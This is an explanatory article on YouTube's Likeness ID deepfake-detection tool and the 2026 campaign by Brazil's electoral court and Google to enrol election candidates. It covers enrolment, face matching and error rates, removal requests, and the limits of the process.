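# YouTube's Likeness ID and candidate deepfakes in Brazil's 2026 elections

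## What did the TSE and Google launch in August 2026?

On 26 August 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) and Google launched a campaign in Brasília to get candidates in that year's elections to enrol in Likeness ID, YouTube's deepfake detection tool. The tool, called Detecção por Semelhança in Portuguese, searches newly uploaded videos for an enrolled person's face and alerts that person to any video in which AI may have generated or altered it. The person can then ask YouTube, which Google owns, to remove the video. Kassio Nunes Marques, the court's president, announced the campaign, and Fábio Coelho, the head of Google Brasil, spoke for the company.

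According to two press reports, the TSE and Google launched a campaign to get candidates to register for Likeness ID, which was already open to any adult YouTube user. The reports' headlines gave the impression of a new product. Diário da Região's *TSE e Google lançam ferramenta para proteger candidatos de deepfakes* (2026), reprinted from the public news agency Agência Brasil, refers to the launch of a tool in its title. The headline of Diarra's *Brazil* (2026), in the English-language Rio Times, refers to a "Deepfake Detection Shield".

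The campaign added the court's endorsement and an appeal aimed at candidates. It came 39 days before the first round of voting and ten days after campaign advertising officially began. Those ten days matter a little because the tool checks each video once, when it is new, and does not go back through YouTube's archive, as PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* explained in May. A candidate who enrolled on launch day would get no alert about a fake posted in the first week of the election campaign.

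### The court and the elections

A branch of Brazil's judiciary, the Justiça Eleitoral, organises and supervises elections. The TSE is its highest body, and its powers come from the constitution, the Electoral Code and the general elections law, according to the Senado Federal, the upper house of Congress. The TSE also writes the detailed rules for each election and judges disputes about them, while regional electoral courts police campaign advertising. The court is in an unusual position when it recommends a company's tool to candidates, because it may later have to rule on videos the tool finds, or on whether the company obeyed an order to remove them.

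In the 2026 general election, Brazilians chose a president, state governors, senators, federal deputies, and members of the state and Federal District legislatures. The first round was on 4 October, and run-offs were scheduled for 25 October. Brazil holds run-offs for president and governor when no candidate wins more than half of the valid votes. According to the Senado Federal text, candidates for these offices would have generative AI for their campaigns for the first time, because the country had held only municipal elections since the previous general vote.

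### What counts as a deepfake

In everyday use, a deepfake is a video, image or recording, made or altered with AI, in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026) emphasizes that the technology can produce highly realistic material that simulates someone's appearance or voice.

The TSE's legal definition is broader in some ways. As Correio Braziliense summarises it, a deepfake is any synthetic audio or video, digitally generated or manipulated, that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person. The definition applies even if nobody is deceived. Throughout the campaign, the court forbids using deepfakes to help or harm a candidacy, even if the people shown have agreed.

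One video shows how much the two meanings can differ. At its national convention on 25 July, the Liberal Party (PL) played an AI-generated video of former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was then under house arrest. The simulated Bolsonaro backed his son Flávio, a senator, for the presidency. The video opened with a notice that the image and voice were AI simulations, so it is hard to call it a fake in the everyday sense. But it was still synthetic video of a real person, made to support a candidacy, and an electoral lawyer the newspaper consulted saw signs of a possible violation.

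Likeness ID is narrower than either meaning, since it looks only for faces in YouTube videos. It did not cover cloned voices when YouTube opened it to all adults in May 2026, according to Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026).

### How the tool reached candidates

YouTube took nearly two years to get from its first announcement to a tool that any candidate could use. *New tools to protect creators and artists*, which YouTube published in September 2024, described two projects. One would detect AI imitations of singing voices within Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material. The other, still in development, would let people detect and manage AI-generated videos showing their faces. The post listed creators, actors, musicians and athletes as the intended users and did not mention politicians. Tubefilter, a trade publication, nevertheless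 connected the effort to the elections in its 5 September report, *YouTube gears up for election season by enlisting creators to combat deepfakes* (2024).

The pilot also began with celebrities. On 17 December 2024, YouTube announced a partnership with Creative Artists Agency (CAA), a large American talent agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *YouTube partners with CAA on helping celebrities manage digital likeness* (2024). Actors and NBA and NFL players were to test the face-detection technology from early 2025. YouTube said in *Partnering with Creative Artists Agency* that it chose this group because some of them had already suffered from AI imitations and their feedback would help refine the system before a wider release.

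That release went to creators in the YouTube Partner Program, which lets people earn money from their channels. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) reported the announcement on 16 September 2025, but creators got access later, in stages. The first eligible creators got their e-mails on 21 October, according to BOOM's *How YouTube’s New Likeness Detection Tool For Creators Works*, and all of them were due to have the tool by January 2026, according to PhoneArena's *YouTube rolls out an AI feature to protect creators from deepfakes*. MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18* put the number of eligible creators at 4 million.

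Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, told Axios at the time that creators could already ask YouTube to remove AI fakes of their face or voice through its privacy process, and that the new technology would "scale that protection". The tool helped people find fakes faster but gave them no new grounds for having them removed, and the same was later true for candidates.

Politicians first got access on 10 March 2026, when YouTube started a pilot with selected government officials, political candidates and journalists. Leslie Miller, YouTube's vice president for government affairs and public policy, told reporters that the risks of AI impersonation were "particularly high for those in the civic space", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). YouTube warned in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*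 that "detection does not guarantee removal". The company said it would continue to protect parody and satire, including material that criticises world leaders.

The restriction to selected politicians lasted about two months. YouTube said in a forum post on 16 May 2026 that it would open the tool to all eligible creators aged 18 or over, gradually over the following weeks. PPC Land noted that the feature was still experimental and not yet available in every country. A YouTube spokesperson said new creators would get the same protection as those who had been uploading for a decade, and Android Authority concluded that almost anyone on the platform would qualify. By August, a Brazilian candidate needed no invitation or following and could open a YouTube account just to enrol.

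### What Google had agreed with the court

The campaign followed a more formal agreement. On 16 July 2026 Nunes Marques met representatives of seven companies: Google Brasil, Meta, X, Telegram, LinkedIn, ByteDance (which owns TikTok) and Joyo Tecnologia (which runs the video app Kwai). According to Correio Braziliense, the companies joined the court's permanent programme against disinformation and signed memoranda tailored to their services.

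The TSE (2026) numbered its agreement with Google Memorandum of Understanding 25/2026. Coelho signed it on the evening of the meeting and Nunes Marques a week later, on 23 July. In it Google undertook to:

- feature a collection of civic apps in its Play Store, and direct users of its services to official information on how to register and vote;
- provide Project Shield, its service for defending websites against attacks that flood them with traffic, to protect those involved in the electoral process;
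- train judges and staff of the electoral courts in its content policies and its measures against disinformation, with occasional sessions for others such as parties and fact-checkers;
- publish a page of election-related search trends, and make its best efforts to create a page explaining its policies for the 2026 elections;
- supply an e-mail address so that SIADE, the electoral courts' alert system for disinformation, could pass on reports about specific content.

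The SIADE channel bears most directly on deepfakes, but its force is limited. Google agreed to receive the reports and assess them under its own policies, and the clause keeps the channel separate from court orders. Luís Antônio da Silva Filho, an electoral lawyer, told Correio Braziliense that such partnerships had played a relevant part in removing illegal content from the platforms. He said their limits included the platforms' use of their own criteria and the difficulty of getting them to comply quickly with court decisions.

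Neither side pays the other under the memorandum. It ends on 31 December 2026, and either side may leave at any time by giving written notice. It sets no penalty for a breach, and the general obligation on both sides is to make "reasonable efforts".

The July memorandum does not mention Likeness ID. It refers to AI only in a cooperation clause, under which the court and Google are to exchange information and good practice on the deceptive use of digital technologies, especially AI systems. The memorandum also provides for regular meetings to settle further measures, and the August campaign may have come out of those meetings, but no specific promise in the memorandum required Google to run it.

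Google did name the tool in its compliance plan, *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), which the TSE's rules required it to file. The plan sets out how Google's services meet their duties under Resolution 23.610, the court's rules on election advertising. A short section on Likeness ID says that eligible creators, candidates and public figures can join through YouTube Studio, the dashboard for managing a channel, and presents the tool as a defence against the abuse of generative AI during elections. The plan is undated, but its latest data run to 31 July 2026, so Google was probably finishing it in the weeks around the launch. It also says that YouTube introduced the tool in 2026, although YouTube had released it to paid creators in October 2025. Google may have meant the opening to candidates and the general public.

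I would not read the mention in the plan as a firm commitment either.

The section on Likeness ID describes how the tool works but sets no enrolment target or deadline for answering a candidate's removal request. Still, the two documents differ in standing, because Google could withdraw from the memorandum by sending a letter but had to submit the plan to the court. In the plan, it offered Likeness ID as part of how it would meet a legal duty.

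### What the court and the company said the tool was for

At the launch, Nunes Marques presented the campaign as a joint effort to preserve fundamental rights online and strengthen trust in the electoral process. He argued that generative AI could do particular damage during an election, and that the tool would let candidates monitor the use of their image and act when they found something potentially irregular. He also argued that protecting identity online helps keep public debate authentic and leaves voters free to choose.

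Coelho spoke more about individuals. According to Diário da Região, he said that tools like Likeness ID help protect people from those who use technology to defame them or to produce misleading content. He said this protection was for everyone but mattered even more for women, whom he described as the usual main victims of attacks on a person's image during elections. He also said that Google had worked with the electoral courts since 2014. He explained that YouTube assesses each removal complaint under its privacy policies and takes the video down if it finds a violation. He did not say that YouTube would apply the TSE's ban on deepfakes to these requests.

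Nunes Marques said the tool does not replace human analysis or the existing means of oversight, but makes it easier to identify content that could harm the image and honour of people taking part in the election. Those existing means included Pardal, a free app through which voters had been able to report irregular campaign advertising to the regional electoral courts since 16 August. Pardal relies on voters to notice and report a problem, whereas Likeness ID can alert an enrolled candidate to a video before any voter complains.

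## How does the tool find a candidate's face in new videos?

Likeness ID can look for a candidate only after the candidate has given YouTube a reference of their face, so the TSE's campaign focused on getting people to sign up.

### Enrolment

To use the tool, a candidate needs a YouTube channel or a manager's role on someone else's. YouTube waived the channel requirement for entertainers in April 2026 (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026), but its help page lists no such exception for politicians. The steps below come from that help page, except for the QR code, which Rijo describes in *Likeness detection* (2026).

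1. On a computer, the candidate opens YouTube Studio and selects "Content detection", then "Likeness", then "Start now".
2. The candidate agrees to let YouTube use biometric technology to search for their likeness. The same consent covers audio from their own videos, for a future voice search.
3. The candidate scans a QR code with a phone, submits an official photo ID and records a short selfie video.
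4. YouTube checks the documents and sends a confirmation e-mail.

Press reports of the August launch said confirmation took up to two days. In April and June, YouTube said it took up to five, and Rijo gave the same figure in November, so five days is the safer assumption. A candidate who signed up on launch day could expect confirmation by the end of August, but one who signed up on 29 September might still have been waiting on 4 October, the day of the first round.

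Sharing one Google account can also cause problems for campaign teams, because YouTube ties the account to the first person who completes its payments verification and anyone else's ID won't match the name on file. YouTube advises adding each person as a channel manager and having them enrol from their own account. Managers and editors can then review matches on the candidate's behalf.

The ID check is there to prevent abuse. In an election, for example, someone who enrolled a rival's face would see a running list of videos showing that rival and could file complaints in the rival's name.

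YouTube uses the selfie video both to verify the person's identity and as the reference for the search. It adds images of the person's face from videos on their own channel, so it has more images of a senator with years of uploaded speeches than of a first-time candidate who opened an account to enrol. More pictures, in varied light and from varied angles, generally improve face recognition, but YouTube has not disclosed how much they help here.

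### From a face to a match

YouTube has described the scan's inputs and outputs but very little about the steps between them. Those steps are probably close to ordinary face recognition, which works roughly as follows.

Software first locates the faces in a video frame, without working out whose they are. A neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers, the face template. Engineers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. FaceNet, a well-known model from Google researchers, produces 128 numbers per face. To compare two templates *a* and *b*, a program can calculate the straight-line distance between them:

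*d* = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₂₈ − b₁₂₈)²]

If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the program reports a match. Other systems apply the same principle to a similarity score, where higher means more alike, and report everything above the threshold.

| Step | Usual practice | What YouTube has disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the faces | Software locates every face in a selection of frames | It detects all faces in a new upload, including those of children and people who have not enrolled |
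| Make templates | A neural network turns each face into numbers | It builds enrolled people's templates from the selfie video and their own uploads; it does not describe the model |
| Compare | A program measures how close each new template is to each enrolled one | It can identify only enrolled people, and immediately discards data on faces that match none of them |
| Report | The program flags pairs that pass the threshold | It puts possible matches on a "For review" list; it does not give the threshold |

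The threshold is the most important detail YouTube has left out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose tests are the usual benchmark for face-recognition software, defines two error rates that depend on it. The false match rate is how often images of two different people score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is how often two images of the same person score below it. A stricter threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so a candidate would have fewer videos of strangers to review, but the tool would miss more fakes.

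A face may appear in hundreds of a video's frames, so a system can require a match in several of them before it reports anything, or pick out the sharpest. But every extra frame is another chance for a stranger to briefly look like the candidate. YouTube has not disclosed how many frames it examines or how it combines them.

YouTube compares the tool to Content ID, its copyright matcher. The comparison fits the basic process, since YouTube uses both to check uploads automatically against a database of references. In its compliance plan, Google attributes the likeness scan to YouTube's automated rights-management system, which suggests that the two share some technology.

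Likeness ID and Content ID match different things. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) explains that Content ID compares a digital fingerprint of an upload with fingerprints of registered audio and video to find reuse of all or part of a recording. An entirely AI-generated speech has no earlier recording to match, so YouTube has to recognise the person. If someone alters a candidate's mouth in a registered television interview, Content ID could still recognise the interview, but the resulting claim would belong to the broadcaster.

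Content ID lets a copyright holder choose in advance to block matching videos, run ads on them or track their audience. Likeness ID instead adds each face match to a list, and the candidate or a colleague must review it and decide whether to complain.

### Is the footage real?

Comparing templates can show who appears in a video, but not whether a camera recorded them. A convincing deepfake of a candidate should produce nearly the same template as genuine footage, because it is made to look like the candidate. Likeness ID therefore needs a separate way to judge whether the footage is synthetic.

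YouTube also separates these questions in its rules for uploaders. Under dispute categories announced on 19 August 2026, an uploader facing a likeness complaint can object that the person does not appear in the video, or that the video is authentic and unedited. PPC Land expected an automated false match to be most likely to lead to the first objection.

It is unclear whether the tool checks first for AI-generated video or for a matching face. YouTube told politicians in March that the tool looks for a participant's likeness "in AI-generated content", which could mean that it picks out synthetic videos and then searches those for faces. The help page describes a search of new uploads for videos that may contain an enrolled person's face, which sounds more like the face check comes first. The order matters because if YouTube searched only videos it had already judged synthetic, it would never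 run the face comparison on a fake that passed as genuine.

YouTube could use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a video is synthetic, the simplest being the uploader's own declaration. It asks people to declare realistic content that they made or significantly altered with AI, and adds a label when they do. Someone who posts a fake to deceive voters has an obvious reason not to declare it. According to Google, creators who consistently fail to declare such content may have it labeled anyway, have it removed, or be suspended from the Partner Program. These penalties are a weak deterrent to someone who opens a new channel just to post one video.

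YouTube can also label a video without the uploader's help. It may do so when the video comes from YouTube's own generative AI tools, when its internal systems detect AI content, or when the file contains C2PA metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for recording a file's origin and edits. According to PPC Land, YouTube also looks for SynthID, a watermark that Google's AI tools embed in their output.

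A C2PA record or SynthID watermark showing that an AI program made a video is good evidence that the video is synthetic. Their absence proves little, because many programs write no C2PA record and a screen recording of a video will generally lose the original's metadata. The fakes with the clearest technical evidence are likely to come from mainstream tools and people who made no effort to hide what they did.

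Labels can also mislead in the other direction, because a label applies to the whole video even if the face is unaltered. Google's plan requires uploaders to declare AI-generated music, among other things. A genuine rally speech with an AI-made jingle behind it could therefore carry an AI label and show the candidate's real face. A system that flagged every AI-labeled video with a matching face as a possible deepfake would flag this speech too.

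YouTube has not disclosed whether Likeness ID uses these labels, the underlying metadata or a separate detector. It warns that enrolled people may see their real faces among the matches, for instance in short clips of their own videos on other channels. This warning is good evidence that the tool does not reliably separate real footage from synthetic. Enrolled people cannot have such clips removed under the privacy rules, though they may have a copyright complaint. Politicians will probably get more matches to real footage than most users, since news programmes, parties, supporters and opponents all post clips of them.

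### How many alerts would be wrong?

An error rate that sounds tiny can produce many errors on a platform as large as YouTube. The two examples below are illustrative and do not use YouTube's error rates.

The first concerns mistaken identity. Suppose that YouTube checks 20 million new faces a day and that one comparison in a million wrongly pairs a stranger with a particular candidate:

20,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 20 false matches a day

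Over the 39 days from the launch to the first round, that comes to 780 videos of other people on one candidate's list.

The volume is plausible, since YouTube puts average uploads at over 20 million videos a day. The number of faces in them could be well above or below 20 million, because many videos contain no face and a single clip of a rally may contain hundreds.

Testers do use a false match rate of one in a million. In a 2020 round of NIST's tests, the most accurate algorithms failed to match 0.25% to 0.35% of genuine pairs of visa photos at that setting, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. ROC (2025), an American vendor, was still citing NIST results at that rate.

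The best systems can operate at much stricter settings, though. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) covered tests in which software searches a whole database for a face. Algorithms from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people they should have found, at a setting where one in a thousand searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a name. The one-in-a-thousand rate applies to an entire search, so the rate for each comparison is far lower.

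Suppose YouTube matched that performance with one million people enrolled, also an invented number. Its 20 million daily searches would produce about 20,000 false matches, or one per enrolled person roughly every 50 days. So a candidate might see 20 strangers a day or hardly any, depending on a threshold that YouTube has not disclosed.

The technology has probably improved since 2024. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned vendor, reported in August that it had come first in most of NIST's latest identification tests, including one against a database of 12 million people. But such results probably overstate how well any tool works on YouTube videos. Mugshots and visa photos are taken in good lighting with the face turned to the camera, while a phone video of a street rally has blur, shadows and people looking the other way. The tests also use real faces, whereas a deepfake may not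 look quite like the candidate. A crude one could fall below the threshold and still fool some viewers.

False matches are also unlikely to be spread evenly. NIST says false match rates should be estimated by comparing people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, because an algorithm can more easily tell a young woman from an old man. A candidate's false matches will mostly be people who resemble them, so candidates with many lookalikes among Brazil's YouTubers will get more of them.

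The second example assumes that YouTube has the right person every time and only has to decide whether the footage is synthetic. Suppose people upload 1,000 genuine clips of a candidate and 10 fakes. The system detects 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine clips:

- fakes flagged: 10 × 90% = 9
- genuine clips flagged: 1,000 × 5% = 50
- share of alerts that are fakes: 9 ÷ (9 + 50) ≈ 15%

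The candidate gets 59 alerts, of which 50 are false alarms, and the detector misses one fake. The detector is reasonably good in this example, but the false alarms outnumber the fakes because there is so much more genuine footage to make mistakes on.

This suggests that the best-known candidates will have the noisiest lists. With 10,000 genuine clips and the same ten fakes, the system would send 509 alerts, fewer than 2% of them for fakes. With 100 genuine clips, it would send 14 alerts, nine of them (64%) for fakes. A little-known candidate for a state legislature might find the list manageable, while a presidential campaign would need staff to work through it. YouTube lets users filter the list by a video's views or a channel's subscribers, which helps a campaign start with the fakes most likely to do damage.

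Neither the help page nor the Likeness ID section of Google's plan gives any error rate for the tool, whether for missed fakes, alerts that show the wrong person or alerts that show genuine footage. YouTube describes the feature as experimental, says it is "still tuning the software" and asks users to report fakes the tool has missed. Its help page tells people that an empty list is normal and means YouTube has not detected unauthorised use of their face, but a candidate's list could also be empty because the tool missed fakes.

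### What the scan misses

In November, the one-time scan still left out older videos, according to Rijo. A candidate who finds an older fake can report it through the ordinary privacy complaint process.

The gap probably also includes the verification period. YouTube needs a template before it can search for a face, so if verification takes five days, a fake posted on the second day would seem to escape detection permanently. So would a fake that the scan misses, because YouTube doesn't mention scanning a video again, even if the software later improves. Copies partly solve this problem, because YouTube scans a re-uploaded fake as a new video, and a campaign that gets an alert about the copy can then look for the original.

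According to PPC Land, YouTube allows likeness claims against private videos and against unlisted ones, which are hard to find without the link. If the scan also covers these videos, it could catch a fake that someone uploads as unlisted and then shares in messaging groups.

The lack of voice matching was a larger gap during the election. YouTube said on its June help page that it was working to extend detection to audio in 2026. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, reported on 24 September that voice would be added to make matches more accurate. But on 5 October, the day after the first round, Stout wrote in *Made on YouTube 2026* that detection of speaking voices was still due "later this year". Enrolment by mobile phone was not yet available either.

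A different voice tool arrived first. On 4 December, YouTube began rolling out detection of AI-simulated singing voices for artists and their representatives, according to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026). The rollout began almost six weeks after the run-offs, and the tool doesn't help politicians whose speaking voices are cloned. Rijo's November explainer still described likeness detection as face-matching technology.

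The tool may still find an audio fake if someone puts a cloned voice over real footage of a candidate, because the face can produce a match. The video may look genuine on the review list, so reviewers should listen to the videos as well as watch them. A face search can't find a cloned voice over a picture of a ballot box, because there is no face to match. Even the planned speaking-voice feature might miss it if YouTube uses voice only to confirm matches already made by face.

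Google described the scan more favourably to the court, the TSE, than to users. Its compliance plan says that YouTube runs a "continuous" scan of all new video content, while the help page describes a one-time search. The two descriptions are compatible if "continuous" means that YouTube keeps checking new videos as they arrive. It would be wrong to read the word as a promise to keep re-examining videos already on the site.

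Google also wrote that YouTube notifies users immediately when it finds their image replicated in synthetic media, and candidates can then analyse the flagged content in real time. The help page gives no timeframe for alerts and describes the results as videos in which a face "may be" altered. The plan's section on Likeness ID omits three warnings that candidates could read on the help page before enrolling, which are that the tool is experimental, can miss fakes and can flag genuine footage.

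## What happens after the tool reports a match?

A match has no effect on the video itself. The video stays online unless the uploader takes it down, or the candidate's team asks YouTube to remove it and YouTube agrees.

### The review screen

Matches appear in the "For review" list in YouTube Studio. Enrolment requires a computer, but people can also review matches in a mobile browser, which helps a travelling campaign team. When the first creators got the tool in October 2025, MacRumors (2025) reported that the list would show each video's title, channel, views and dialogue. If "dialogue" means a transcript, staff could spot a false confession without watching every clip.

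Selecting "Review" next to a video gives the team three choices:

- submit a likeness removal request, which starts a complaint under YouTube's privacy rules;
- submit a copyright removal request, if someone has used the candidate's own material without permission;
- move the video to the archive, which takes it off the list and leaves it live on YouTube.

The copyright option suits cases such as a hostile channel reposting the campaign's own advert. It usually won't help with a clip from a televised debate, because the broadcaster normally owns that footage. YouTube also asks people to consider exceptions such as fair use before they file.

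A deepfake made by altering the campaign's advert could justify either a privacy complaint or a copyright request, and the copyright request may lead to a harsher penalty for the uploader. In its compliance plan, Google describes copyright warnings that work much like YouTube's Community Guidelines penalties, under which three strikes in 90 days can end a channel. Privacy complaints fall under separate rules. When YouTube began accepting them against AI fakes, Tubefilter's *YouTube will remove videos that include “realistic” genAI recreations of people’s faces* pointed out that an uploader might lose the video but face no other penalty. YouTube warns that it suspends accounts that violate people's privacy but doesn't specify how many violations that takes.

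Archiving makes sense for genuine footage, false matches and jokes the candidate can tolerate. The team can return to the "Archived" tab at any time and start a privacy complaint, for example if a clip that looked harmless begins to spread.

### Who can act for the candidate

The candidate doesn't have to handle any of this personally. YouTube treats anyone with the role of Manager, Editor or Editor (limited) on the channel as an authorised representative and doesn't ask them for further proof. YouTube still fills in the candidate's full legal name on the request form, using the identity check. YouTube staff reviewing the request may also see a still from the candidate's selfie video to help them identify the right person.

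A campaign worker without a channel role has a harder time complaining about a fake. Under its Privacy Guidelines, YouTube refuses complaints from co-workers, employees, companies and most relatives, though it accepts them from a legal representative. A press officer without a role who spots a fake on Saturday night may therefore need to find the candidate or a lawyer. Campaigns would do well to assign roles early and choose the people carefully, since an editor could archive a damaging fake by mistake or complain about a video the candidate would rather ignore.

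A team can withdraw a removal request through a link in YouTube's confirmation e-mail, which leads to a short form. It might do so after learning that the footage is real, or when the complaint is attracting more attention than the video. YouTube warns on its complaint form, *Submit a Privacy Complaint against AI-generated or other synthetic or altered content*, that deliberately false complaints can lead to account suspension or legal consequences.

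### What YouTube considers

YouTube had warned politicians in March that detection would not guarantee removal, and its criteria leave plenty of room for refusal. To qualify, a video should show a realistic altered or synthetic version of the person, according to YouTube's *Protecting your identity*. Reviewers then consider:

- whether the content is altered or synthetic;
- whether it carries a disclosure telling viewers so;
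- whether the person is uniquely identifiable;
- whether the content is realistic;
- whether it contains parody, satire or other public interest value;
- whether it shows a public figure in sensitive behaviour, such as crime, violence, or endorsing a product or political candidate.

YouTube also considers newsworthiness and consent. It doesn't publish how much each factor counts or in which direction, so predicting its decision on a particular video involves some guesswork.

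Candidates should rarely have trouble meeting YouTube's identification requirement. YouTube asks whether other people could recognise the person from the video, and considers a first name alone or a fleeting image unlikely to be enough. A clip that shows a candidate's face throughout and has their full name in the title should easily meet the requirement.

Disclosure is harder to assess. A label presumably counts against removal, because it makes viewers less likely to be fooled. But it does not rule removal out, and a labelled video of a candidate endorsing a rival could still meet several of the other criteria.

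The factor about public figures probably favours removal. It covers two of the fakes a campaign has most reason to fear, a false confession to a crime and a false endorsement of an opponent. But a candidate's prominence also makes it easier to argue that a video has public interest value. If a news programme replays a fake confession to debunk it, the tool may report the programme as a match, and YouTube would have good grounds to leave it up.

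YouTube's Leslie Miller said that a video of a world leader that is "clear parody" is "likely to stay up", as quoted in techyes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. Her answer doesn't cover parody that many viewers take seriously.

### Notice, deadlines and appeals

After receiving a complaint, YouTube notifies the uploader and gives them a chance to remove or edit the content. It shares the video's URL and the relevant timestamps, but not the complainant's name or contact details. Withholding the name does little to protect a candidate, because the uploader of a fake can easily guess who complained.

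If the uploader removes the offending material, YouTube closes the complaint without ruling on it. Otherwise its staff review the video. Making the video private isn't enough, because the uploader could make it public again at any time. This rule is sensible for an election, when a fake could reappear just before the vote.

Google and YouTube's Privacy Guidelines describe the uploader's deadline differently. Google told the TSE that once YouTube has confirmed the details of a complaint, YouTube gives the uploader 48 hours to remove or blur the content before a compulsory review. In the guidelines, YouTube says only that it "may" give the uploader time, and doesn't specify how many hours. The guidelines would let YouTube skip the wait for an obvious fake, while Google's plan mentions no such exception. Neither document sets a deadline for YouTube's own decision.

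| Step | Published time limit |
| --- | --- |
| The tool lists a match | None on the help page; Google told the TSE that notification is immediate |
| YouTube notifies the uploader | None |
| The uploader removes or edits the video | 48 hours in Google's plan; unspecified and discretionary in the Privacy Guidelines |
| YouTube reviews the video and decides | None |
| YouTube e-mails the outcome to the candidate | None |

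Google also told the court that the tool lets candidates make a "direct and swift" removal request. That fairly describes filing a request, but it doesn't commit YouTube to granting it or to answering quickly.

If YouTube refuses to remove the video, the candidate has no published route of appeal under the privacy rules, and YouTube reserves the final decision. The video could still be removed for another reason, as PPC Land (2026) noted in March. The campaign can report it under the Community Guidelines, which prohibit impersonation and some manipulated content. It can also use Google's legal removal form, which accepts complaints based on electoral rules, or go to the electoral courts.

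Uploaders can dispute a likeness claim under the categories YouTube announced in August, but the Privacy Guidelines contain no deadline for filing or answering a dispute.

The appeal process that Google describes in most detail is for videos removed under its Community Guidelines, not for likeness removals. Uploaders have 30 days to appeal, and a person reviews each appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, which counts 482,453 appealed videos in a single quarter. In training slides on a TSE site, Google also says it notifies creators of removals so that they can file counter-notifications, but the slides describe its products in general. Either side in a likeness dispute would be unwise to rely on the 30-day limit.

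### How many matches lead to a request?

YouTube has said only roughly what happens after a match. Axios reported on 10 March 2026 that, according to the company, creators using the tool over the previous year had flagged relatively few videos for removal. YouTube's Amjad Hanif said that most of what they found "turns out to be fairly benign or additive to their overall business".

We can learn little about candidates from this, because Hanif was describing creators, who may welcome a fan's AI clip for the attention it brings, and he was speaking on the day politicians first got access. The number of requests could also be low because many matches show genuine footage, which the privacy rules don't cover, or because some people never check their lists. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* was less positive about the small number and argued that turning matches into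 action was harder than finding them.

A candidate would find it more useful to know what share of requests YouTube grants and how long it takes, but Hanif gave neither figure. Google's compliance plan contains pages of removal statistics, including 1,282,754 videos uploaded from Brazil that YouTube removed under its Community Guidelines, but no count of likeness requests or their outcomes.

### One candidate, two videos

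Suppose Teresa Vidal, an invented candidate for a state legislature, enrolled in August and gave her press officer an editor's role on her channel. At noon on Friday 2 October, two days before the first round, a new channel posts a 40-second video in which she appears to admit taking money from a school meals contract. AI produced the face and the voice, but the video has no label saying so. The tool lists it that afternoon, and the press officer files a removal request at 6 p.m.

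Her request is strong because the video is realistic, viewers can identify her, nothing suggests a joke, and it shows a public figure confessing to a crime. The uploader has also broken YouTube's disclosure rule, since Google's examples of content that creators must disclose include a public figure falsely shown admitting to a theft. YouTube would probably remove the video once someone reviewed it.

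The reviewer has to be satisfied that the video is fake. For altered footage, YouTube invites the complainant to link to supporting evidence, such as the original recording, but a confession generated entirely by AI has no original. Vidal can deny that she confessed, but a candidate who really had confessed on camera would deny it too. If the file has no watermark or other record of its origin, the reviewer may find it hard to decide.

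Timing is the bigger problem. If YouTube gives the uploader the full 48 hours after the candidate files, that period ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, an hour after the polls close. For it to end before voting began at 8 a.m. on Sunday, she would have had to file by 8 a.m. on Friday, four hours before the video existed. YouTube could choose to remove the video on Friday night, but it has not promised to.

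Multiple copies of a video would take more work to report because the tool presents each match separately. The ordinary complaint form takes at most five items at a time, so 30 copies would need at least six forms.

On the same Friday, a comedy channel posts a song in which Vidal's face appears on a soap-opera villain bathing in banknotes and school lunches. Vidal may well find it more insulting than the confession, but a removal request would probably fail because the video carries an AI label, viewers are unlikely to mistake it for real footage, and it satirizes someone seeking public office. YouTube also has no published deadline for refusing this request, though the wait matters less here because a refusal would leave the video up anyway. Her press officer would do better to archive the match than to request removal.

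The harder case might come on Saturday, if someone posts only the eight seconds in which the villain says "I took the money", without the song, the bathtub or the label. The clip would be a new upload, so the tool should scan it separately. If the face looks real enough in close-up, Vidal would have a good argument for removal, but less than a day to get the clip taken down before voting starts.

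### Free expression and delay

YouTube has good reasons to refuse some removal requests. Candidates have a motive to suppress videos that ridicule them and genuine footage that embarrasses them. If YouTube granted every request, they could do this in the week when voters were paying the most attention. A wrongful removal on the Saturday before a Sunday vote is also hard to reverse in time.

Brazil's electoral judges have to balance similar concerns. In a case about online election advertising, TSE judge André Mendonça wrote that the court should interfere as little as possible in public debate when ruling on urgent requests, especially those about political speech or criticism of officials and parties. To get an urgent order, an applicant must also show that it probably has the right it claims and that waiting risks harm. Mendonça granted part of the request in that case.

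YouTube's process can suppress speech even when YouTube never upholds a complaint. A comedian who gets a privacy notice may delete a lawful parody to avoid trouble, and YouTube then closes the case without deciding whether the complaint had merit. Vidal's weak request could succeed this way, while the anonymous channel behind the fake confession could ignore its notice and keep the video up through the vote.

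These concerns justify careful criteria, but they are a poor reason to leave the decision without a deadline. Giving the uploader time to act makes most sense in an ordinary privacy dispute, where blurring a bystander's face may solve the problem and save the rest of the video. A fake confession has no comparable part worth saving. A short deadline for realistic, unlabelled videos of candidates in the last days before a vote would not affect the parody and would still let a person check the confession.

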